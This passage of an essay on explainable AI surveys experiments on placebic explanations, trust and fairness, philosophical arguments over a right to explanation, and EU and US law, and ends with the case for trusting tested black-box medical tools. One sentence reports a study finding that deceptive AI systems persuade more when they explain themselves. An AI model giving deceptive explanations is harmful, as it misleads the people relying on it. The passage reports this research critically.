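| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood the model better, but their test results left them less confident than before they saw any explanations. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to explanations, since a disappointing score might lower anyone's confidence.

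Clinics don't test patients on their heatmaps, so the screened woman would probably stay at the second stage. She would feel that she understood her score better but wouldn't find out how little she could predict.

Explanations that reveal a model's weaknesses may get worse ratings. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,150 people on a website where an AI guesses what they are drawing. People who saw similar drawings felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Drawings that showed how the AI might have reached a different answer did not always have this effect, because they exposed its limitations. Chatbots may add to the problem because easy answers from a source that seems authoritative can make a shallow explanation feel deep, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns.

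### Trust and placebic explanations

The idea of a placebic, or empty, explanation comes from an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a researcher approached 120 people who were about to use the copier and asked to go first. The researcher gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty one and 94% when given the real one. When the researcher had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

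This experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, although people often cite it as proof. The famous difference is between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that for large and small favours together, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, which is too uncertain to rely on. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), by Folkes, reports further experiments at photocopiers, in which people agreed less often when the researcher said "because I don't want to wait" than when the researcher claimed to feel sick, so they were paying attention to the reason. Two other experiments failed to reproduce Langer's result.

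In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how such explanations affect trust in an app that appeared to recommend meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were.

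| Participants out of ten who | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people in each group, these results are only tentative evidence that empty explanations increase trust, and Eiband and colleagues treat them that way. They recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, so that researchers can tell whether a benefit comes from an explanation's content or just its presence.

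Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, make a stronger case for this baseline, arguing that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none. They taught chess tactics to online workers, giving them useful explanations, empty (placebic) ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", or none. The three groups were about equally satisfied, which doesn't support the claim. Their pension experiment didn't support it either. People were as satisfied with an AI assistant that gave empty explanations as with one that gave useful ones, but they were no more satisfied with their practice than people who had read no explanations.

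Placebic explanations are still a good baseline. The chess experiment found a pattern that a satisfaction survey would have missed. While the assistant was helping, people given placebic explanations did better than people given none. Once they were on their own, they did worse than people who had read useful explanations.

Other studies have found that explanations can reduce trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals, people who read full explanations trusted the system less than people who read none. The researchers suspect the explanations were too long or too complex. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Papenmeier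 found that a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and that meaningful explanations could not make people trust a bad classifier.

But *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) found the opposite in a survey of 162 people, which used an unreliable system and a task whose answers people could hardly judge. People who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than people who saw only its predictions. These results most likely differ because people resist a bad explanation when they can judge the output in some other way, such as by their own opinion of the song. Few patients can judge a risk score in any other way, so they are probably easier to mislead than most of the volunteers in these experiments.

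### Fairness

People may also care whether a system has treated them fairly, even when they can't change the result. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), wrote stories about people who had been unlucky with an algorithm. In one, a driver called Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The researchers compared four ways of explaining such decisions:

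- how much each fact counted for or against her
- what she would have had to change, such as doing less of her driving at night
- a similar driver, Claire, who had an accident the following year
- how many people of her age, sex and driving record qualified

In an online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 stories. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none. Their fairness ratings depended so much on the story that any effect of the explanations was undetectable. In another experiment, 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation applied to the same person, and their ratings did differ between kinds. A refused applicant normally gets only one kind of explanation, so the 325-person experiment is closer to real life.

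A later experiment found a clear effect by asking about different aspects of fairness separately. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether Kim could contest it, and whether a human had overseen the decision. Participants then rated how well the bank had informed Kim and how fair its procedure was.

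Explanations improved the ratings for information and accounted for 22% of the variation in them that other factors in the experiment left unexplained. The chance to contest the decision improved the ratings for procedure and accounted for 14% by the same measure, and it helped about equally whether or not the bank had given an explanation. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating.

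A bank that explained itself was almost bound to score better on information, because those questions asked whether the bank had been thorough and whether Kim would understand the decision. People's overall rating of fairness was linked much more closely to procedure than to information. An additional point for procedure went with about 0.9 points more for overall fairness, compared with about 0.3 for an additional point for information. A bank that explains its refusals but allows no appeal is therefore improving the part of fairness that seems to matter less to people.

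Participants were judging Kim's treatment, not their own. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), which came closer to a real refusal, online workers learned whether an algorithm had passed or failed them on a qualification test. Yurrita and colleagues note that people tend to rate a system as fairer when it decides in their favour. A person who has just lost a flat may be harder to convince that the decision was fair than a stranger reading about Kim.

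### Accepting a bad outcome

People can think a procedure is fair and still not accept the result. Before their online experiments, Binns and colleagues asked 19 people to think aloud about 15 stories each. Participants were more willing to accept a refusal if the explanation included a realistic alternative. When a lender told an applicant how much more income he would have needed, one participant said it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives."

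When an explanation showed that the person could have done nothing differently, participants instead tended to say that the person didn't deserve the outcome. One complained that statistics about women's bank accounts offered "no information you can do anything with". So explaining a refusal to someone who can't change anything may make it harder to accept. That reaction may be right if the refusal was unfair, but it weakens the argument that explanations comfort people.

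Some outcomes seem so bad that an explanation does not make them seem fair. The stories included passengers whom an algorithm had removed from overbooked flights. Almost all participants thought this very unfair, although most of the stories came with an explanation. Binns and colleagues left the flights out of the online experiments because participants disagreed so little about them. The photocopier experiment may also suggest that empty reasons stop working when the burden on the listener is high.

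### Frustration and distress

An explanation can frustrate people if it shows them a mistake they can't correct. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying whether people saw a model's explanations and whether they could give it feedback. When the model was poor, explanations frustrated people who couldn't give feedback. The participants were using the model but didn't have to live with its decisions, so a tenant whose refusal letter cites someone else's eviction could well be much angrier.

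A formal right to appeal may not fully resolve the sense of having too little say. Yurrita and colleagues asked participants how much say Kim had in the process, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could contest the decision itself, and −0.65 if Kim could contest who had made it. Participants thought Kim had too little say even with an appeal. Yurrita separately interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them and clarity about who was responsible.

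*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) criticises most fairness research for treating explanations as ends in themselves instead of as part of contesting a decision. This criticism is fair where people can contest decisions, but it offers less guidance for patients who have nothing to contest.

None of these experiments measured distress. Most took well under an hour and collected ratings straight away, so they can't show whether a patient worries more in the weeks after reading an explanation, how long any comfort lasts, or whether she regrets having asked. A screening programme could find out by randomly offering explanations to some women and tracking their anxiety until the next screening round. Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, which may be why researchers so often report them.

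### What more trust is worth

Whether more trust helps or harms a person with a choice depends on how good the system is. The screened woman has the same MRI whether or not she trusts the score, so more trust can benefit her only by making her feel better, if comfort counts as a benefit.

The organisation that runs the system can gain much more. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) says openly that explanations in symptom-checker apps are meant to win enough trust for users to follow the app's instructions about where to seek care, which reduces the burden on the health system. The user wants to find out what is causing her symptoms. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 researchers and practitioners had used explanations to increase trust, but only four had tested them in a user study.

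An operator could also use a misleading explanation to protect a bad system. Suppose a screening company wrongly refuses 100 tenants a year because it confuses them with other people, and a regulator investigates if it gets 20 complaints. With no explanation, 30 tenants complain, and the regulator makes the company fix the error. If the company tells them they were refused "because of your risk profile", some are satisfied and only 15 complain. The 100 tenants may feel slightly better, but the company will wrongly refuse another 100 next year. A truthful explanation that mentioned an eviction on someone else's record would probably lead to more complaints than silence, so the company has a reason to prefer the vague one.

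The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an explanation can do harm even if everyone who receives it is content. All the tenants could have complained, but the explanation discouraged some of them. Eiband and colleagues quote a similar worry, that a company might offer "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) adds that deceptive systems can strengthen belief in misinformation by explaining themselves, so truthful competitors may not offer much protection.

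One could reasonably reply that reassurance is valuable when the system is sound. If the scoring model works well and the woman will have her scan anyway, worrying for two weeks about whether the model made a mistake would do her no good. Doctors comfort patients without expecting it to change their treatment, and an explanation that helps her sleep is valuable for the same reason. Even placebic explanations may have honest uses. Eiband and colleagues suggest showing them to a new user until the system has enough information about that person to give a real explanation.

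The woman can't tell whether her reassurance is justified. A placebic explanation could comfort her just as much if the model were useless, so her comfort is no evidence that the model is sound. If the clinic has trial results, it could reassure her with those instead. They could mislead her too, just as a false accuracy figure led Lai and Tan's participants to trust a model more. But a regulator or a journalist can check a trial result, which nobody can do with a claim that the algorithm needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

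## Whether people are owed explanations that cannot help them act

People can have a claim to information that does them no measurable good. A patient may be entitled to read her medical file even if it changes neither her treatment nor her mood. Some philosophers think the same is true of explanations of serious algorithmic decisions. Others think people have a claim to an explanation only because they can use it to defend their interests, and some deny that there is a general right to one. Experiments on perceived fairness can't settle this, because people can be content with treatment that wrongs them.

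### A refusal with no reason

In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother and main carer, Carmen, wanted him to move in with her when he left treatment. The manager of her apartment complex had to screen him first, and used CrimSAFE, a product CoreLogic sells to check criminal records against criteria the landlord has chosen. CoreLogic reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying record, but not what the record was, when it dated from or how the case had ended. Mikhail had no criminal convictions. The manager turned him down without knowing these details or considering whether a man in his condition could commit a crime.

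Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that the Arroyos suffered two wrongs, the refusal and not being told the reason for it. Carmen eventually learned the reason, but too late to do anything meaningful with it. Learning it sooner might not have helped much because, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, landlords and employers rarely reverse a decision after someone shows that the report behind it was faulty.

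Catherine Taylor of Arkansas had a similar experience, but she could do more about it. She lost a job at the Red Cross because a screening company, ChoicePoint, had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. She then found at least ten other companies with false information about her, one of which had a policy of never changing its records when people reported mistakes. But unlike Carmen, Catherine at least knew what the companies were accusing her of, so she could warn the next employer or supply a better report of her own.

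### Practical and cognitive agency

Rubel and his co-authors distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to judge and interpret one's own situation. They take the idea of cognitive agency from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who separates deciding what to do from deciding what to believe.

On their account, a person has a claim to information about a decision system on grounds of practical agency if four conditions hold:

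- the information would help her to act effectively
- she needs that help because the system has restricted what she can do
- the system's effects bear heavily on a significant part of her life
- the information would let her correct or mitigate those effects

Her claim is stronger if the system makes errors and supposedly judges her on things she is responsible for, such as crimes.

The fourth condition rules out most users who have no decision to make. Rubel and colleagues drop this condition for claims based on cognitive agency. They hold that a person has a claim to information about any decision system that affects a significant part of her life, whether or not she can do anything about the result. This claim, too, is stronger if the system supposedly judges things she is responsible for. Both claims are "defeasible", meaning that strong enough opposing reasons, such as cost, can outweigh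 them.

This is compatible with the earlier result that information has no decision value for someone with only one option. That result concerns how well she can expect to do, and the principle of cognitive agency concerns what other people should tell her.

Carmen's case shows how understanding could be valuable. Mikhail could no longer speak, so he couldn't tell her what the record might be. From CoreLogic's report alone, she couldn't tell whether he had hidden a serious crime from her, the company had confused him with a stranger, or it was counting an old charge that the authorities had withdrawn. The third was true. Each possibility would have given her reason to feel differently about her son, the manager and the company.

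A fair housing group took CoreLogic to federal court, where the details of such a refusal are useful, so she isn't a perfect example of someone who cannot act. To test the principle, we have to imagine that she could not sue, complain or warn anyone. Even then, it seems bad to leave her wondering about her son. But some of our sympathy probably comes from the injustice of the refusal, which an explanation would not have put right.

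### Lies that spare feelings

The main argument for the principle is about lying. Thomas Hill Jr., as Rubel and colleagues summarise him, holds that deceiving people is an affront to their autonomy even if it doesn't change what they do, because it stops them from interpreting the world properly. This applies even to a kind lie. Suppose a doctor tells a dying man that his test results are fine, and the man spends his last week as he would have anyway. Many people would say the doctor wronged him.

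Rubel and colleagues extend this from lying to withholding information. If an institution doesn't tell someone a fact about an important part of her life, she may understand her situation as badly as if it had lied to her.

Withholding an explanation may not wrong someone in the way a lie does. A liar gives someone a false belief, whereas a person who is told nothing usually knows that she lacks information. People also often withhold useful information without wronging anyone. In an example from Rubel and colleagues, someone who wants to cook healthier meals needs recipes, but nobody has a duty to send them. Silence seems wrong mainly when the silent party helped to make the decision, has the information and could easily share it. CoreLogic met all three conditions when it left out the record on which it had based its report.

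If Hill is right, giving someone an unfaithful explanation may wrong them more than giving none. A clinic that sends the screened woman a plausible but false reason for her score gives her a false belief about her own situation, even if it reassures her. The clinic would respect her cognitive agency more by admitting that nobody knows why the model scored her image so highly.

### How much detail a person needs

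Cognitive agency requires less technical detail than practical agency, which can require enough detail to find and fix an error. For a background check, Rubel and colleagues think it might be enough for people to learn that an algorithm produced the result, that it has important limitations, that few rules govern it, and which factors mattered most. They judge what people are owed by how morally important the information is. Carmen had a strong claim to know that an automated system had done the check and had not taken her son's condition into account, but she would have had a much weaker claim to know CoreLogic's business plans.

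Rubel and colleagues apply the same test to Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. His practical agency is a reason to give information mainly to his lawyers, who could use it in an appeal. His cognitive agency is a reason to tell Loomis himself that a proprietary algorithm was involved, how well it predicts reoffending, and which factors led to his sentence. They see no reason to think details of how COMPAS works would help him understand his situation.

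They also conclude that the courts did respect his cognitive agency, because the sentencing court gave its own reasons for the sentence. That is a low standard, since a judge could sincerely give those reasons and still have been swayed by a score that nobody had explained.

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a statistical model and admitted that it would not correct faulty data, because one correction would mean recalculating everyone's scores. Rubel and colleagues think cognitive agency may require only a general account of the model, a frank assessment of its flaws, and an admission that the district was unwilling to pay for corrections. Much of this information is about the district rather than the model.

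By the same reasoning, the screened woman could ask to be told that a model selected her, roughly what it responds to, where it tends to go wrong, and that staff follow a fixed cut-off. This would fit on half a page without a heatmap. Her claim is weaker than Carmen's in one respect, because nobody thinks a mammogram score reflects something she is responsible for.

Rubel and colleagues consider the objection that their principles would entitle everyone to endless information. They reply that the principles apply only when the effects are serious, which excludes music recommendations and makes airline prices a borderline case. Another objection is that most people would never use the information. They compare this to medical consent, where few patients refuse treatment after hearing about it, but all of them should still hear about it. People who would rather not know can also waive their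 claim to the information.

Rubel and colleagues extend the argument to onlookers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people seemed more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Rubel and colleagues think that white people, who have little personal stake in this, still have a claim to know about it, because citizens need such information to judge the society they help govern. This claim still depends on people being able to act on the information, though they would act collectively.

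### Informed self-advocacy

A rival argument bases the right entirely on what people can do with an explanation. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest him without telling him the charge and execute him a year later. K. can't influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to comply with them, or contest a mistake. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy.

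According to Vredenburgh, an interest supports a right if three conditions hold. The interest must be important, widespread and under threat. The proposed right must protect it better than the alternatives would. And the burden must be tolerable to everyone, including those who have to provide the explanations. Vredenburgh argues that the interest in informed self-advocacy meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

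Vredenburgh is concerned with explanations of rules. To contest a decision or help shape a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To meet the rule in future, they need to know what generally leads to success. A simplified description is often enough. For example, the Australian government looked for welfare fraud with an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, and so accused many seasonal workers of claiming too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

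Vredenburgh also wants people to have free expert help, because they can't be expected to understand every institution they deal with. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known that they had grounds to complain.

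Vredenburgh accepts that people refused state benefits can't use an explanation of the refusal to overturn it unless there is an appeals process. The right to an explanation is meant to work alongside other measures, such as appeals. So we should ask what the right still offers people who can't advocate for themselves at all.

There are still reasons to give people explanations they cannot act on. A right that protects a widespread interest can belong to people who cannot use it, just as people in a safe constituency have the right to vote even though their votes are unlikely to change the result. A landlord also can't tell which refused applicants will apply elsewhere, sue or give up, so the simplest rule is to give all of them the reason. And an expert who helps people for free may find a pattern of discrimination after collecting many such explanations, even if it is too late to help the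 people who brought them in.

But these reasons support a general practice of explaining, and they don't apply when nobody affected could ever use the explanation. Suppose an officer could tell Josef K. the charge a minute before his execution, with nobody else present. K. could not contest it, comply with the law or campaign to change it, so informed self-advocacy gives the officer no reason to tell him, but cognitive agency does. Anyone who thinks K. should hear the charge has some reason to accept that people can have a claim to an explanation even when they can't act on it. Someone who thinks the only wrongs are the trial and the execution can reject this.

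### Human and algorithmic decisions

Neither argument requires that a computer made the decision. Jongepier and Keymolen defend this point in *Explanation and agency* with the example of an overworked doctor who phones a patient to tell him that he has heart problems and needs surgery, but explains nothing. The patient has as much right to ask why as he would if software had made the diagnosis. People are also happy to let software choose their songs and routes without an explanation. Jongepier and Keymolen conclude that human and algorithmic decisions call for the same treatment, and that what matters is which decision was made and how it is justified.

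They base the right on "deliberative agency", the ability to form judgements and plans for one's own reasons. A person has a right to an explanation if lacking one undermines this ability in some important matter, and if another person or institution has the relevant knowledge or is responsible for providing it. Algorithms raise the problem more often than people do only because people usually understand algorithms less well than they understand one another.

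Like Rubel and colleagues, Jongepier and Keymolen draw on the ethics of lying. In their main example, a borrower falsely promises to repay some money, so the lender agrees to a loan when he is really giving the money away. The example shows how deception undermines a choice, so it is less helpful for people who have no choice to make. Jongepier and Keymolen also define a useful explanation as one that lets a person evaluate a decision and possibly contest it. Someone who can't contest a decision could still evaluate it, so their view partly supports explanations for people who can't act.

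The kind of explanation also matters. Jongepier and Keymolen use Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?", which asks for causes, and "what for?", which asks for reasons. An employee who has just lost her job wants her manager's reasons, not an account of the manager's brain activity. A heatmap of a mammogram seems closer to the account of brain activity. On their view, the woman being screened should be able to ask the people responsible why they rely on the model and why they think a high score justifies a scan.

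### Whether explanation is the right remedy

Treating humans and algorithms alike could also mean demanding less of algorithms. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that defenders of the right have no good reason to demand more justification for some automated decisions than similar areas of policy need. They consider several versions of the right, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right to a general account of the whole system. They argue that in most cases the right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They allow exceptions, such as when only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider them too rare and scattered to support a right.

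Catherine Taylor's case seems to support them. She most needed a copy of her file and the power to correct it, and an account of how ChoicePoint matched names would have added little. Rubel and colleagues themselves propose that people have a separate claim to correct false data. Even Carmen could have learned most of what she needed from a copy of her son's record.

The objection is less effective against the appeal to cognitive agency. If the aim is for someone to understand what happened to her, telling her is a good way to achieve it. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that such understanding isn't important enough to impose a duty on every institution, or that general publicity about screening companies would provide it. But publicity would not have told Carmen whether her son had hidden a crime. It also matters less that such cases are rare if the information is easy to provide. The two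 sides may not disagree much, since Rubel and colleagues argue only for a claim that other considerations can outweigh, and Karlan and Kugelberg argue against a stronger one.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes than establish a right to explanation, for three reasons. First, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors made a difference in a complex model. Second, people sometimes want to know why a factor counted. A mortgage applicant refused for having no history of long-term loans, for instance, could reasonably ask whether the bank treats that history as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely of wealth, but software has no reasons of its own to give. Third, the right would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and the police than anyone demanded when people made the decisions.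 Taylor thinks a system's results are enough to condemn it if it consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility.

Outcomes are good evidence for a regulator, but they reveal little about one person's case. Suppose an audit found that a screening product wrongly rejects 2% of applicants. Carmen would learn that the product makes mistakes, but not whether her son's refusal was one of them. Elanor Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect autonomy and serve the other purposes of explanation.

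The practical difficulties are also smaller when people need only modest information. CoreLogic could have printed the record it had found without explaining how an opaque model worked. The company and the landlord had reasons for their criteria, even if the software had none. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) similarly argues that people need to be able to explain decisions, which they can do with support from an opaque system if they use it in the right role. The paper opposes uses of AI that leave people only checking its outputs, and the apartment manager didn't even have anything to check.

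Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the people they judge a certain kind of consideration, and that relying on opaque automated systems can violate this duty. This fits the Arroyo case well, because the manager refused Mikhail without considering the charge or his condition. Their argument also suggests that a later explanation would have been a poor substitute for considering him properly.

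### The cost in accuracy

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz object that the right could lead to worse decisions. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. They argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover suitable criteria as they go. For example, a university choosing a researcher may recognise a kind of promise that nobody had thought to list. If it has to defend its choice by checkable criteria, it may end up counting publications instead. Cordasco and Véliz think this trade-off applies to human decision-makers as well as AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust can sometimes justify one.

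The value of a right to an explanation depends on whether people can act on it. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and none of them can contest it. A system that uses only checkable criteria wrongly refuses 80, but half of those win on appeal, which leaves 40, fewer than under the opaque system. If appeals take too long to be of use, all 80 refusals stand, and the opaque system is better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a right designed for people who can act may harm people who can't.

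The trade-off need not arise in every field. CoreLogic marketed CrimSAFE as a tool for applying criteria the landlord had already chosen, so disclosing the record would not have made its results less accurate. Reading mammograms is more like choosing a researcher, because nobody can list in advance every pattern that predicts cancer. But a clinic can tell the screened woman the few facts her cognitive agency requires without changing the model.

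Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* warns that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are too unreliable for finding or overturning unfair decisions, and may create misplaced trust. It concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable. This is a good reason not to rely on feature attributions in an appeal, but an institution can still disclose its rules, its data and its own part in the decision.

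### What the law gives

Legal rights to an explanation mostly exist to help people challenge decisions, but people usually don't have to show that they can challenge one. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15, people can obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

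Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) read Articles 13 to 15 as giving people information about automated decision-making, but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a more generous view in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

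The court said that the main purpose of this information is to help people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. But the customer doesn't have to prove that a challenge would succeed, or even intend to make one, so someone who only wants to understand a refusal is also entitled to the information.

The word "solely" in Article 22 may exclude many people. Rubel and colleagues note that one could read the article so narrowly that any human involvement, even a rubber stamp, exempts a decision. On that reading, a European landlord who simply passed on a refusal like Mikhail's might owe the applicant a copy of the data but no explanation of the logic.

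Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Rubel and colleagues think cognitive agency requires, and the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the person can act on it.

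However, Article 86 applies only to certain high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. Mammogram software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it is on that list, so the article probably would not help the screened woman. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article would start to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended text.

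A separate EU directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. According to Dirutigliano and Baldini, its Article 11 includes an explanation as part of a right to have a human review a decision. This ties the explanation more closely to a remedy than Article 86 does.

In the United States, lenders must give consumers the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. Vredenburgh contrasts this with discrimination law, under which employers have to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination. The credit rule covers every refusal, even when the applicant could do nothing to improve their chances.

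American rules on background checks offered the Arroyos and Catherine Taylor less. According to Rubel and colleagues, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a screening company check people without telling them if it keeps strict procedures for accuracy. Some companies deny that the Act applies to them. Employers have to warn candidates before acting on a bad report, but often don't. The Act doesn't specify when people should be notified, so notice may arrive after the job or flat has gone. Late notice can still help someone understand what happened, but only if it includes the reason.

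## The case for trusting tested tools whose workings are unknown

A patient can reasonably rely on a tool nobody can explain if trials have shown that people do better with it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge AI models by the standards they apply to drugs, and that a general demand for explainable models could lead to deaths. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this kind of view the "fiercest competitor" of explainable AI. This view matters especially for people like the screened woman, who can benefit from a well-tested model without having anything to decide.

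### London's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors have long relied on treatments, such as aspirin and lithium, without knowing how they work.
2. Trials can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows how.
3. Plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, and have led doctors to harm patients.
4. So a rule that all medical AI must be explainable has no good basis, and it will harm patients whenever it leads a hospital to choose a less accurate model.

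London limits this argument to fields such as medicine, where people know much less about what causes what than they do in structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know most of the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. In medicine, about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why each one would work. Doctors also can't fully explain their own judgement. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), which opposes London's conclusion, cites the observation that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

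In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" only if nobody has shown that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

A hospital could still demand both a trial and an explanation, and the history of aspirin gives no reason not to. Demanding an explanation does harm only if it leads to a less accurate model, delays a useful one, or tempts people to mistake an association for a cause, as they might have done with asthma and pneumonia. The history of aspirin doesn't show how often any of this happens.

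### The drugs and the failed theories

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years without knowing how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain, fever and inflammation. London's figure of nearly a century fits only if we include related drugs, such as the willow-bark extract salicin, which doctors were using for rheumatic fever in the 1870s.

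Lithium is a better example because its workings are still uncertain. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that it had helped ten patients with mania. Cade suspected that mania came from a poison in patients' urine. While testing that theory, he injected guinea pigs with a lithium compound, which led him to think of trying lithium as a treatment. The theory was wrong, but trials over the following decades confirmed that lithium helps to prevent episodes of mania.

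Doctors started using aspirin and lithium because of experience, not randomised trials, which became common only after the 1940s. Experience is good enough when a headache goes away within an hour, but it also convinced doctors for centuries that bloodletting worked. A mammogram score predicts cancers that may take years to appear, so radiologists can't find out from daily practice whether acting on it helps. The comparison with aspirin and lithium therefore supports trusting an AI model only if researchers have tested it properly, as they eventually did with the drugs.

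Discovering how aspirin worked was useful too, because it helped drug companies design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, caused fewer ulcers, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The history of breast cancer surgery shows what can happen when doctors trust a theory too much. From the 1880s, the American surgeon William Halsted treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He thought that cancer spread outwards in an orderly way, so removing more tissue should stop more cancers from returning. This operation, the radical mastectomy, remained standard for most of a century. In 1971 Bernard Fisher and colleagues began a trial that randomly assigned more than 1,600 women to the radical operation or less extensive treatment. After 25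 years, survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

Beta-carotene seemed likely to prevent lung cancer because it can neutralise molecules that damage cells. An American trial gave it, along with vitamin A, to smokers, former smokers and people who had worked with asbestos. The researchers stopped the trial early, in 1996, because people taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths than people taking a placebo.

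But the theory was only part of the reason for that trial. Researchers had also noticed that people who ate more fruit and vegetables got less lung cancer. AI models learn from the same kind of association, so the beta-carotene case is as much a reason to test black-box models as it is to test theories.

### How a trial can do without a mechanism

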